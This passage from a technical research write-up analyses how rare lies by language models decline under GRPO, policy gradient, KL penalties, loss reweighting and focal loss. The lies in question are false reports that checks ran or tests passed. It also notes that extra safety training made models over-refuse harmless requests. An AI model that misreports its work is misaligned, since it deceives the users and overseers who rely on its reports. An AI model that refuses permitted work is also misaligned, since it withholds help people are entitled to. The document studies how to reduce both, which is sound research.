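Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, points out that with rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of a reward of 1, so GRPO penalises rare failures heavily. If lies earn 0 and honest answers earn 1, then at a lie rate of 0.1% a lie scores −31.6 after this scaling and an honest answer scores +0.03.

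In the one-prompt model, the push becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Cutting the rare answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% then takes about 43 units of time, and cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 137. Each tenfold cut takes only 3.2 times as long as the one before.

This depends on knowing the true standard deviation, but GRPO has to estimate it from the group. In a group of 16 with one lie, the lie scores −3.9 however rare lies are overall, and a group without a lie produces no update. Once lies are much rarer than one in 16, the expected push is about $3.9p$. The lie rate then falls 3.9 times faster than under plain policy gradient, but its decline slows in the same way, and cutting the rate from 0.1% to 0.01% takes roughly 2,300 units.

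Natural policy gradient removes the factor of $p(1-p)$, so $z$ falls at a constant speed. With exact gradients it converges exponentially, as Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) showed in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, but with sampled answers it has a positive probability of settling on a wrong answer for good. Each sample substantially raises the sampled answer's score, so an unlucky run can make a wrong answer so probable that the model never samples the alternatives again. Mei and colleagues also proved that, within a broad class of methods that learn from their own samples, no method can both be certain to find the best answer and have a chance of converging faster than $1/t$.

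Their analysis assumes that every answer earns a positive reward. In natural policy gradient, sampling a lie with a reward of exactly zero does not make it more likely, so the model would not lock onto it in this way, but it could still lock onto the half-truth with a reward of 0.9. Mei and colleagues also describe an exception to the trade-off, in which the trainer sets a baseline between the best reward and the second-best. That requires knowing both rewards, which is easy when the grader gives only 1 or 0 and harder when it gives partial credit.

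### Proofs of the 1/t rate

The slowdown in the one-prompt model agrees with established theory for softmax policies that have a separate score for each answer. Mei, Xiao and colleagues showed in their 2020 paper that, with exact gradients, an answer's score changes in proportion to

$$\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the answer's probability, $r(a)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. A rare answer's score therefore moves slowly whatever the number of alternatives.

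From equal starting probabilities and with a learning rate of 0.4, they proved that the gap between the average reward and the best reward is at most $5K^2/t$ for $K$ answers. The gap is also eventually at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the best and second-best rewards. With one honest answer and one lie, the gap equals the lie rate, so the lie rate must be between $1/(6t)$ and $20/t$, or between 0.0017% and 0.2% after 10,000 steps. The one-prompt calculation gives about 0.0125%, after correcting for $z$ moving twice as fast when the two answers have separate scores.

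An entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the probabilities spread out, speeds up convergence from $1/t$ to exponential, but the policy converges to a slightly different target. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a bonus of strength $\tau$, the final lie rate is $1/(1+e^{1/\tau})$. For $\tau = 0.2$ that is 0.67%, so a model that started at 0.1% would end up lying more often. Mei, Xiao and colleagues propose turning the bonus off after a first phase, but then the $1/t$ rate applies again.

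With sampled answers the theory is harder, and researchers usually measure regret, the total reward lost during training. For one honest answer and one lie, this is the expected number of lies that the model produces. The one-prompt model predicts that this number grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, because each tenfold cut uses the same number of lies. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proved a logarithmic upper bound for learning rates of at most

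$$\frac{\Delta_{\min}^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max}\log(nk)}$$

for $n$ steps and $k$ answers, where $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest shortfalls in reward among the worse answers. Over a million steps with one honest answer and one lie, the limit is about 0.0006. Adding a half-truth that earns 0.9 lowers it about a hundredfold.

An earlier paper, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), also claimed logarithmic regret. Lattimore reports that other researchers found a small problem in the proof, and correcting it probably leaves a slightly weaker bound. The guarantee of eventually reaching the best answer depends much less on the learning rate. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves it for any fixed learning rate in a continuous-time version, provided that no two answers have the same expected reward. This guarantee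 is of little use to a developer who has to stop training after a few thousand steps, because convergence may take longer.

### What the one-prompt model leaves out

Above all, the model leaves out parameters shared between prompts. Sharing can help because lies on different prompts may all lead to updates of the same weights. If one shared $z$ governed every prompt that model B receives, a batch of 1,024 different prompts would contain 0.92 lies on average, and each lie would help correct that $z$.

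Sharing can also stop progress altogether. Suppose training on other prompts pushes $z$ upwards with a constant strength $u$, perhaps because it rewards confident reports of success. The push against lying weakens as lies become rarer, and the two forces balance where $p(1-p) = u$. With $u = 0.001$, the lie rate settles at about 0.1%. This would look like ordinary slow convergence, but more training wouldn't reduce the lie rate any further.

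Adam would help only if $z$ were a separate parameter. Its average step would then be proportional to $\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$ when most batches contain no lie, much like GRPO with a known standard deviation.

The theory for shared parameters is less reassuring than the theory for separate scores. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) shows that policy gradient eventually reaches the same $1/t$ rate for a single prompt whose answers share features, but the constant in front can be prohibitively large. Language models also build each answer one token at a time, as a sequence of decisions. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed multi-step problems in which policy gradient takes an extremely long time to converge, even with exact gradients. These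 are worst cases, and a lie about a skipped check need not resemble them.

Treating all lies as one answer works well when the training examples are the model's own outputs. Averaging the gradients for its lies, in proportion to how often it tells them, gives exactly the gradient of $\log p$, and the same holds for honest answers and $\log(1-p)$. But a lie written by a person or another model may be one that the model would almost never tell, so suppressing it could leave the model's usual lies untouched. Honest answers from elsewhere have a similar problem, because much of the training signal may teach the model their wording rather than honesty.

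Finally, most reinforcement learning for language models includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trainer maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, the best policy in the one-prompt model multiplies the original odds of lying by $e^{-1/\beta}$. With an original lie rate of 1%, a $\beta$ of 0.5 gives a final rate of 0.14%. Similarly, Mroueh proves that the success rate under GRPO with such a penalty settles at a fixed point that depends on the original model and the strength of the penalty. With this kind of penalty, the lie rate stops falling at a level above zero, and more sampling cannot lower it further.

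## Weighting and resampling rare cases

When a class contributes little to the gradient, the most direct remedy is to multiply its contribution. If skipped-check prompts make up one training example in 1,000, giving each a weight of 1,000 offsets their rarity. Long-tailed learning methods differ in what they multiply and when.

### Correcting for class frequency

Inverse-frequency weighting replaces the average loss with

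$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_{y_i}\,\ell_i, \qquad \omega_y \propto \frac{1}{\pi_y}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\pi_y$ is the share of the data that belongs to its class $y$. The aim is high balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of the classes and so counts each class equally, whatever its size. In ImageNet-LT, a photograph from the smallest class would get 256 times the weight of one from the largest.

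A ratio that large is often too much. A common softer version uses the square root of the inverse frequency, which brings the ratio down to 16. Cui and colleagues proposed another in 2019, which replaces the number of examples $n_y$ in a class with an effective number

$$E_y = \frac{1-\beta^{n_y}}{1-\beta}$$

and weights the class by $1/E_y$. The setting $\beta$ lies just below 1. The reasoning is that a new photograph of a common class often resembles one already in the collection and so adds less information. With $\beta = 0.999$, the 1,280 photographs in the largest class count as 722, the 5 in the smallest count as 4.99, and the ratio of the weights is 145. With $\beta = 0.99$ it is only 20.

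Oversampling draws rare examples more often and leaves the loss unchanged. On average it produces the same gradient as weighting, but individual steps differ. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) gives a small example where a group makes up 60% of the target population but only 10% of the sample. With a learning rate of 0.5, weighted SGD can move away from the best solution even when it starts nearby, while SGD with resampling stays close. The same thing can happen with skipped-check prompts. If a batch of 64 contains one such prompt with a weight of 999, that prompt has 94% of the batch's total weight, and the next one appears 16 batches later on average. Oversampling spreads the correction over many batches. However, if there are only a few distinct rare examples, the model may memorise them because oversampling repeats them.

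Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the scores instead. During training it adds the logarithm of each class's share to that class's score:

$$-\log \frac{e^{z_y + \tau \log \pi_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + \tau \log \pi_k}}$$

The added term lowers the score of a rare class much more than that of a common one, so the network has to learn higher raw scores for rare classes. At test time the classifier uses the raw scores. A trainer can instead apply the correction after ordinary training, by subtracting $\tau \log \pi_k$ from each score. Suppose a network gives 70% to a class with 90% of the data and 30% to a class with the other 10%. With $\tau = 1$, the correction divides each probability by the class's share of the data and rescales the results to sum to 100%. The rare class rises to 79%, so the classifier now picks it.

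Terven and colleagues retrained only the final layer on balanced batches, which makes sense because a network can learn useful features from imbalanced data even if its last layer favours the common classes.

### Why the weights fade

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights can lose their effect if training goes on long enough. They trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they no longer had a clear effect. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, about the same as the 78% agreement among models that differed only in their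 random starting point.

They also removed images from one class to create an imbalance. This clearly shifted the predictions, and weighting the loss did not correct the shift. L2 regularization, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the loss weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.

On separable data, which the network can classify perfectly, cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the parameters. Examples far from the decision boundary soon have almost no gradient, and the few closest to it determine where the boundary goes. For a linear model, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji et al., 2022) gives an intuitive reason why weights cannot change this. Giving an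 example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and copies do not change which points are nearest.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that when a linear model can separate the data, the weights affect how fast training converges but not the direction it converges to. The distance from that direction shrinks roughly as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps with or without weights, though suitable weights reduce the constant factor. The best weights are larger for examples near the decision boundary, an idea related to focal loss, which weights examples by difficulty. When a linear model cannot separate the data, the weights change the solution that training converges to.

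Wang and colleagues attribute the fading effect of weights to the shape of the loss. Cross-entropy falls off exponentially as the network becomes more confident in a correct answer, so multiplying it by a constant soon makes little difference. The weights kept their effect when they replaced cross-entropy with a loss that falls off as a power of the confidence. In their neural-network experiments, this loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. They also point out that additive score corrections, such as logit adjustment, have the same weakness without regularization or early stopping.

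A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), supports the main finding. Networks trained to classify cats and dogs with importance weights between 128:1 and 1:128 converged to the same predictions after about 230 passes through the data. L2 regularization again restored some of the weights' effect when the classes were balanced, but weighting did not help on imbalanced classes, with or without L2 regularization. The replication used three random seeds per setting and closely followed the original design, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of data.

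### What weights do early in training

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the first few hundred steps of training. They trained a three-layer convolutional network with Adam on four MNIST digits, using 100 images for each of two digits and 10 for each of the other two, and recorded how it classified the training images as it learned.

| What the network could tell apart | Without weights | With inverse-frequency weights |
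|---|---|---|
| The two common classes from each other | step 40 | about step 70 |
| Common classes from rare ones | step 150 | about step 70 |
| The two rare classes from each other | step 183 | about step 70 |

Without weights, the loss on the rare classes rose at first, much like the minority initial drop that Francazi and colleagues described. Adam did not prevent this delay in learning the rare classes. With weights, the losses on common and rare classes fell together. The timing depended on which digits were used, because some are harder to tell apart than others, but weighting sped up learning of the rare classes in every combination that Zhao and Thrampoulidis tried.

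They explain the order with a simplified model. It replaces the network's layers with freely adjustable features for each image, uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, and starts from very small parameters. The model then learns one distinction at a time. If common classes are $R$ times larger than rare ones, learning the last distinction takes $\sqrt{R}$ times as long as learning the first. Weighting by the square root of the inverse frequency reduces this ratio to at most $\sqrt{2}$ for any $R$. For $R = 10$ the ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.1, and for $R = 1{,}000$ from 32 to 1.4.

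In this simplified model, training with and without weights leads to the same solution. The MNIST run does not show this because it covered only early training, and the theory does not yet cover test data or cross-entropy. Still, the two results fit Byrd and Lipton's finding that weights mainly change how soon a network learns its rare classes.

### Does the fading matter for a model that samples?

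Byrd and Lipton counted which label the model gave each image. But a language model samples its answers, so a weight can still help by making a wrong answer less likely, long after the most likely answer has stopped changing.

The following derivation applies the previous section's one-prompt model to model A's skipped-check prompts, which make up 0.1% of the training data. Their lie rate starts at 90%, and a separate parameter controls it. The trainer supplies honest target answers and uses a learning rate of 0.1. The table shows the lie rate on these prompts.

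| Training steps | No weight | Weight 32 (square root of inverse frequency) | Weight 1,000 (inverse frequency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 79% | 3.7% | 0.10% |
| 100,000 | 14% | 0.32% | 0.010% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1% | 0.032% | 0.0010% |

A test that checks only the most likely answer eventually stops showing the advantage of weighting. The weighted model passes after about 31 steps and the unweighted one after about 31,000, but the unweighted model's lie rate remains about 1,000 times higher even after both pass. Late in supervised fine-tuning, the lie rate is about $1/(\eta \pi w t)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi$ the rare cases' share of the data, $w$ their weight and $t$ the number of steps, so weighting still lowers the lie rate by a factor of about $w$.

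The fading found in classifiers is therefore less of an objection here than it first appears. However, the calculation ignores noise from small batches and assumes separate parameters for each kind of prompt. Real prompts share parameters, so a large weight on one kind also changes the answers to others.

The power-law loss that Wang and colleagues proposed would also reduce the training needed in the one-prompt model. If the loss is $1/m$, where $m = -z$ measures how strongly the model favours honesty, cutting the lie rate from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 150 units of training instead of 9,002. Nobody seems to have tried this loss for honesty, and it would be awkward to apply to text because it acts on individual tokens, so it would also make the model too certain of the target's exact wording.

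### Evidence from short fine-tuning runs

Post-training usually stops early by the standards of these experiments. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Trainers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) connects ordinary fine-tuning to early stopping in theory. It is reasonable to infer that post-training stops early enough for weights on rare contexts to work, but the BERT experiment measured paraphrase labels and used plain SGD without weight decay.

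The closest practical evidence comes from safety training. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its earlier safety training, and adding a few safety examples helps prevent this. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied which safety examples help most. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for three passes over 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples.

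In a preliminary test, they compared four kinds of example, pairing harmful or harmless requests with refusals or compliant answers. Refusals of harmful requests worked best, so their behaviour-aware sampling selects only those and spreads the selection across categories of harm. The table compares one version, which draws equally from each category, with random selection. An automatic judge assigned the scores, which run from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful).

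| Safety examples added | Random selection | Refusals, balanced across categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

With 150 examples, or about one per batch of 128, the balanced refusals halved the harm score, while randomly selected ones cut it by 38%. The advantage nearly vanished at 1,000 examples, when random selection also covered the categories well. The balanced refusals also did better on four other models with 50 and 100 examples, though some of the improvements were small.

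The paper's headline figure, a 41% reduction, matches the result of another selection method with 100 examples, which is 0.5% of the training data, not the 0.05% stated in the abstract. That method scored slightly worse with 150 examples than with 100, and Pham and colleagues report no error bars for it, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

The study suggests that a small share of well-chosen examples can change how a model behaves in a rare context within a few hundred steps. It does not isolate the effect of weighting, because its larger samples contain new examples, whereas weighting only increases the emphasis on existing ones. For model A, the equivalent examples would be honest admissions that a check was skipped, drawn from many kinds of task. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) describes a method that recalculates the weights at each step of fine-tuning so that the next update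 lowers the loss on a chosen target set as much as possible. A trainer could also use the honest admissions as that target set, so that the weights would depend on what the model still gets wrong instead of a frequency fixed in advance.

### Lies that never reach the batch

For model B, there is no rare kind of prompt to weight, and giving every prompt a weight of 10 is just a learning rate ten times higher. The trainer could instead weight the lies themselves, but only those that turn up in a sample. In policy-gradient training, the update with a weight $w$ on lies is

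$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(r_i - b)\,\nabla \log p(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{prompt}_i), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} w & \text{if answer } i \text{ is a lie} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If no answer in the batch is a lie, $w$ multiplies nothing, and most batches contain no lie once lies are rare enough.

A larger weight increases the push from each lie, but it increases the noise by the same factor. Each answer contributes a push of $w$ with probability $p$ and almost nothing otherwise, so the average push is $wp$ and the standard deviation is $w\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Over $N$ answers, the ratio of noise to average push is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, which does not depend on $w$. With 1,024 answers and a lie rate of 0.01%, the noise is about three times the average push.

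A weight of $1/p$ would keep the average push constant as lies become rarer. At a lie rate of 0.01%, the weight would be 10,000, and with a learning rate of 1, a single sampled lie would lower $z$ by about 9.8 in one step. This would happen in roughly one batch in ten. Such a large jump also affects truthful statements that share parameters with the lie, and if the grader has wrongly labelled an honest answer as a lie, the weight magnifies the mistake. Smaller weights spread over more sampled lies are safer, but the lies still have to be found.

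Logit adjustment is even harder to carry over. It needs a fixed list of classes and the frequency of each, but a lie has no class or score of its own. Adjusting the scores of individual tokens would favour rare words, whether or not they appeared in honest answers. The nearest equivalent would subtract a constant $\tau$ from the log-probability of every dishonest answer and then renormalize, which multiplies the odds of lying by $e^{-\tau}$. In the one-prompt model, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ converges to the same policy, with $\tau = 1/\beta$. Applying the correction without training would require a grader to check the sampled answers before users saw them.

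Final-layer retraining has a related problem. In an image classifier, each row of the last layer belongs to a class, so rebalancing the rows changes which class the model predicts. In a language model, each row belongs to a token that appears in both honest and dishonest answers. A trainer could still fit the last layer to honest answers in rare contexts. Example weights might have a more lasting effect in this case, because *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses last-layer retraining with fewer trainable parameters than examples. But the same changes would alter word choice everywhere, and the last layer alone may not be able to pick out the contexts where the model lies.

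### The weight built into GRPO

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation already gives rare failures extra weight, and a short derivation shows how much. Suppose a group of $n$ answers to one prompt contains $k$ lies with a reward of 0 and $n-k$ honest answers with a reward of 1. The average reward is $(n-k)/n$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(n-k)}/n$, so each lie receives an advantage of

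$$-\frac{(n-k)/n}{\sqrt{k(n-k)}/n} = -\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

A single lie therefore gets $-\sqrt{n-1}$, which is the −3.9 given earlier for a group of 16. Some versions estimate the standard deviation with $n-1$ in the denominator, as *SPPO* (2026) does, and the lie then gets −3.75.

The size of the resulting update follows from a formula by Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They prove that the whole group's update equals its standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient of $\log p$ for the successful answers and the average for the failures. In the one-prompt model that difference has size 1, so a group with one lie lowers $z$ by $\sqrt{n-1}/n$, or 0.242 when $n = 16$. When lies are rare, about $np$ of all groups contain exactly one, and the expected push is

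$$np \times \frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{n} = p\sqrt{n-1}$$

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that if GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of rewards in each group of $n$ samples, its expected push against lying would be the ordinary policy gradient times $(n-1)/n$. For rare lies, the ordinary policy gradient is close to the lie rate $p$. With the division, GRPO's push is larger than the ordinary policy gradient by a factor of $\sqrt{n-1}$, but it still shrinks in proportion to $p$.

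Bay and Yearick's exact formula also covers groups with more than one lie. At a lie rate of 0.1%, it gives the following values.

| Answers per group | Advantage of a lone lie | Groups without a lie | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2.65 | 99.2% | $2.6p$ |
| 16 | −3.87 | 98.4% | $3.9p$ |
| 64 | −7.94 | 93.8% | $7.8p$ |
| 128 | −11.27 | 88.0% | $10.9p$ |
| No limit | | 0% | $31.6p$ |

Larger groups of answers help, but the benefit grows slowly. Bay and Yearick give a rule for how many answers a prompt needs before its average update reaches a chosen fraction of the value it would have with an unlimited group. By this rule, reaching 90% at a lie rate of 0.1% takes about 1,250 answers to a single prompt, and they note that the rule underestimates the number needed at such extremes.

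Part of this extra push is equivalent to a higher learning rate, since the division also enlarges the updates from evenly split groups. Dividing by the standard deviation doubles the update from a group with 8 lies in 16 and multiplies the update from a group with a single lie by 4.1, so the single lie gains a factor of only about 2 relative to the evenly split group. On 215,608 mathematics problems with known model success rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of the gradient from extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. The formula also predicts a gain for model A. On a prompt that produces lies 90% of the time, the expected push from a group of 16 is 0.26, compared with 0.09 for ordinary policy gradient.

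Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, identify another limit. Among groups that contain both successes and failures, a wrong answer to an easy prompt receives too small a penalty on average, because one failure in a small group makes the prompt look harder than it is. If the model lies once in 1,000 answers, one lie in a group of 16 is penalized as if the model lied once in 16. They correct for this with a running record of the model's success across batches, and report better results on mathematics and code. That record could make the weight on a sampled lie more accurate, but it adds no information from the 98.4% of groups that contain no lies.

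DAPO, a related method, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until it has enough mixed ones. In the one-prompt model, each update then pushes equally hard against lying, and only the amount of sampling grows as lies become rarer. With 64 mixed groups of 16 answers per update and a learning rate of 0.1, each tenfold cut in the lie rate takes about 95 updates. One update requires about 64,000 answers at a lie rate of 0.1% and about 640,000 at 0.01%. In practice, the number of answers that can be graded therefore limits training before the number of updates does. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the same tendency in GRPO on reasoning problems, where a shrinking number of failures get ever larger negative advantages, which makes corrections sparse and potentially unstable.

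### What the ordinary prompts pay

A weight on rare cases changes the model's behaviour on prompts where it cannot tell whether the rare case applies. Suppose that a test log is cut off before the end, and that in 1% of such cases the check had been skipped. If the training targets state what actually happened, a model trained with cross-entropy on many such examples will learn to answer "skipped" with probability

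$$\frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

where $q$ is the true share, here 1%, and $w$ is the weight. Without a weight the model answers "skipped" 1% of the time. With a weight of 10 it does so 9% of the time, and with a weight of 1,000 it does so 91% of the time, although the check took place in 99 cases out of 100. This is the non-separable case in which Xu and colleagues found that weights have a permanent effect. So on prompts where the evidence is clear, weighting speeds up learning, and on prompts where it is unclear, weighting makes the model confess to things it did not do.

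A better target for the truncated log is "I can't tell from this log whether the check ran." This answer matches the evidence, so the model doesn't have to guess, and a trainer can give it extra weight without pushing the model towards false confessions. But if the model learns to give it on complete logs too, users will get needless hedging. The training data should therefore include complete logs where "the tests passed" is correct, with enough weight that the model still gives that answer.

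Pham and colleagues saw a similar side effect in safety training. As they added more safety examples, their models refused more harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The last few hundred examples made the models more cautious but little safer. Measured helpfulness on ordinary instructions stayed stable, which suggests that a trainer who tests only typical prompts could miss the problem. A matching test for honesty would use prompts where the model did the work and has the evidence, and count how often it still wrongly reports a failure or declines to give a clear answer.

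GRPO's built-in weight, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, has a different drawback. With rewards of 0 and 1, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO maximises an increasing function of the success probability, so for a single prompt it still favours the same answers. With graded rewards, it may favour different ones. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained the language model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events and rewarded it with scores that are highest on average when the model reports its true probability. Dividing by the standard deviation made the stated probabilities too extreme, and increasingly so, while the share of correct top choices stayed about the same. A model trained this way would become overconfident in what it tells users, and an honesty grader that checks only whether the final answer is right would not detect the problem.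 For rewards that depend on how confident an answer sounds, a trainer can drop the division, but training will then correct rare failures less strongly.

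## Focal loss

Focal loss sets each example's weight from the model's confidence, giving less weight to examples that the model already handles well. Unlike inverse-frequency weighting, it doesn't require the trainer to know which examples are rare.

### Easy background in object detection

Focal loss comes from object detection, in which a network finds and labels the objects in a photograph. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) addresses one-stage detectors, which classify about 100,000 candidate regions of each image in a single pass. Background regions can outnumber object regions by 1,000 to 1. Most background regions are easy to recognise, but each still adds a little to the loss. Two-stage detectors reduce the imbalance by first discarding all but one or two thousand regions.

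Suppose an image has 100,000 background regions, which the network labels correctly with 99% confidence, and 100 object regions, where it gives the correct label only 10% probability. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.01 for each background region and 2.3 for each object region, for totals of about 1,005 and 230. About 81% of the loss then comes from regions the network already labels correctly.

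Focal loss shrinks the easy part:

$$-(1-q)^\gamma \log q$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the loss discounts easy examples. At $\gamma = 0$, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. At $\gamma = 2$, which worked best for Lin and colleagues, an example with $q = 0.9$ keeps 1% of its cross-entropy loss and one with $q = 0.1$ keeps 81%. In the image above, the background's total loss falls from 1,005 to 0.1, while the objects' total loss falls only from 230 to 187.

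Lin and colleagues tested the loss on COCO, a standard detection benchmark, with their RetinaNet detector. COCO is scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. Plain cross-entropy scored 30.2, the best fixed weight on object regions raised that to 31.1, and focal loss reached 34.0. A larger RetinaNet scored 39.1, while the best earlier two-stage detector in their comparison scored 36.8. These scores are now only of historical interest. *Residual Objectness for Imbalance Reduction* (2019) reached competitive accuracy without focal loss, using ordinary cross-entropy and an added module that learns whether a region contains any object.

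Lin and colleagues examined a trained detector and found that raising $\gamma$ barely changed how the loss was spread among object regions, but concentrated nearly all of the loss from background regions on a few hard ones. The benefit therefore seems to have come mainly from down-weighting easy examples of the common class.

Focal loss also changed which fixed weights worked best. With cross-entropy, a weight of 0.999 on objects and 0.001 on background, roughly the inverse of their frequencies, lowered the score to 25.1. With focal loss at $\gamma = 2$, the best weights were 0.25 on objects and 0.75 on background. Adding focal loss to full inverse-frequency weights would therefore probably overcorrect.

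### The push on a rare lie

In the one-prompt model, the honest answer is the correct one, so $q = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the lie rate. The derivative that Lin and colleagues give for focal loss then makes the push on $z$

$$p^\gamma\,\bigl[\,p - \gamma(1-p)\log(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

The table compares it with the push from cross-entropy, which is $p$. This table and the other calculations for models A and B are derivations, not published results.

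| Lie rate | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.0029 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.000003 |
| 0.09% | 0.0009 | 0.000000002 |

Focal loss pushes harder than cross-entropy only when the model lies more than about 70% of the time. When the lying rate $p$ is small, its push is about $3p^3$, so each further tenfold cut in $p$ takes about 1,000 times as long as the one before. Cutting $p$ from 10% to 1% takes about 113,000 units of training, compared with 92 for cross-entropy, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% takes about 111 million, compared with 902.

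For model B, focal loss makes supervised fine-tuning about 400,000 times weaker. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has the opposite effect.

Model A lies on 90% of its skipped-check prompts, so focal loss suits it better. In the earlier estimate of the minority initial drop, ordinary prompts that the model answered correctly 99% of the time produced a gradient 11 times as long as the rare prompts did. With focal loss at $\gamma = 2$, the rare prompts' gradient is about 370 times as long as the ordinary prompts' gradient, so the ordinary prompts could no longer make the model lie more at the start of training.

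But focal loss also slows the correction once it is under way. With the learning rate of 0.1 and the separate parameter from the previous section's table, the lie rate on skipped-check prompts after 10,000 steps is 77% with focal loss and 79% with cross-entropy. After 100,000 steps it is 29% with focal loss and 14% with cross-entropy, and after a million steps it is 11% and 1.1%. A sensible schedule would start with focal loss, while ordinary prompts could outweigh the rare ones, and then switch to cross-entropy.

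Focal loss favours contexts where lying is usual and nearly ignores small probabilities of lying in ordinary contexts.

Focal loss is harder to use with language models because it acts on single tokens. An honest status report might differ from a dishonest one in a single word, and the model may already give the honest word 99% probability. Elsewhere, the same target may use one of several equally good phrasings, to which the model gives 30%. Cross-entropy pushes 70 times harder on the phrasing than on the honest word. Focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ pushes more than 200,000 times harder, so almost all of the training would go toward matching the target's style.

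### Rare classes that are not hard

Researchers on long-tailed data have also found that rare classes are not always harder to learn. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which accuracy did not consistently rise with the number of training images, and some tail classes scored higher than head classes. Class weights based on frequency put unnecessary emphasis on those tail classes. Focal loss avoids this, but it gives too little weight to rare classes that the model gets only slightly wrong.

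If model A lied on 1% of its skipped-check prompts instead of 90%, inverse-frequency weighting would multiply the push from those prompts by 1,000, while focal loss would divide it by more than 3,000. So which method looks better depends on how often the model lies in the rare context, which the trainer has to measure by sampling.

A recent variant keeps the shape of the focal factor but goes back to frequency. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Focal-SAM*, weight each class by $(1-\pi_k)^\gamma$, where $\pi_k$ is the class's share of the data, so the model's confidence plays no part. They also don't apply the weight to the loss itself. They apply it to the loss's sharpness, which is how much a class's loss rises after a small change to the parameters:

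$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho}\; \sum_k (1-\pi_k)^\gamma \,\bigl[L_k(w+\epsilon) - L_k(w)\bigr]$$

Adding this term to the ordinary loss steers training toward parameters around which the loss is flat, especially for rare classes. For the ordinary loss, Li, Xu and colleagues build on logit adjustment and related methods that change the scores or margins of rare classes. When they fine-tuned the image model CLIP and tested it on images from other sources, their method improved existing methods by about 0.5% to 4.3%. It took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as the standard method for finding flat solutions.

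For model A, the skipped-check prompts have a share of 0.001, so at $\gamma = 1$ they get a weight of 0.999 and the ordinary prompts get 0.001. The weighting can't target model B's lies, because they don't belong to a rare kind of prompt. Flatness might help an honesty correction survive later fine-tuning, which changes the parameters again, but this is a guess, since the experiments covered only image classification.

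### Calibration and sampled answers

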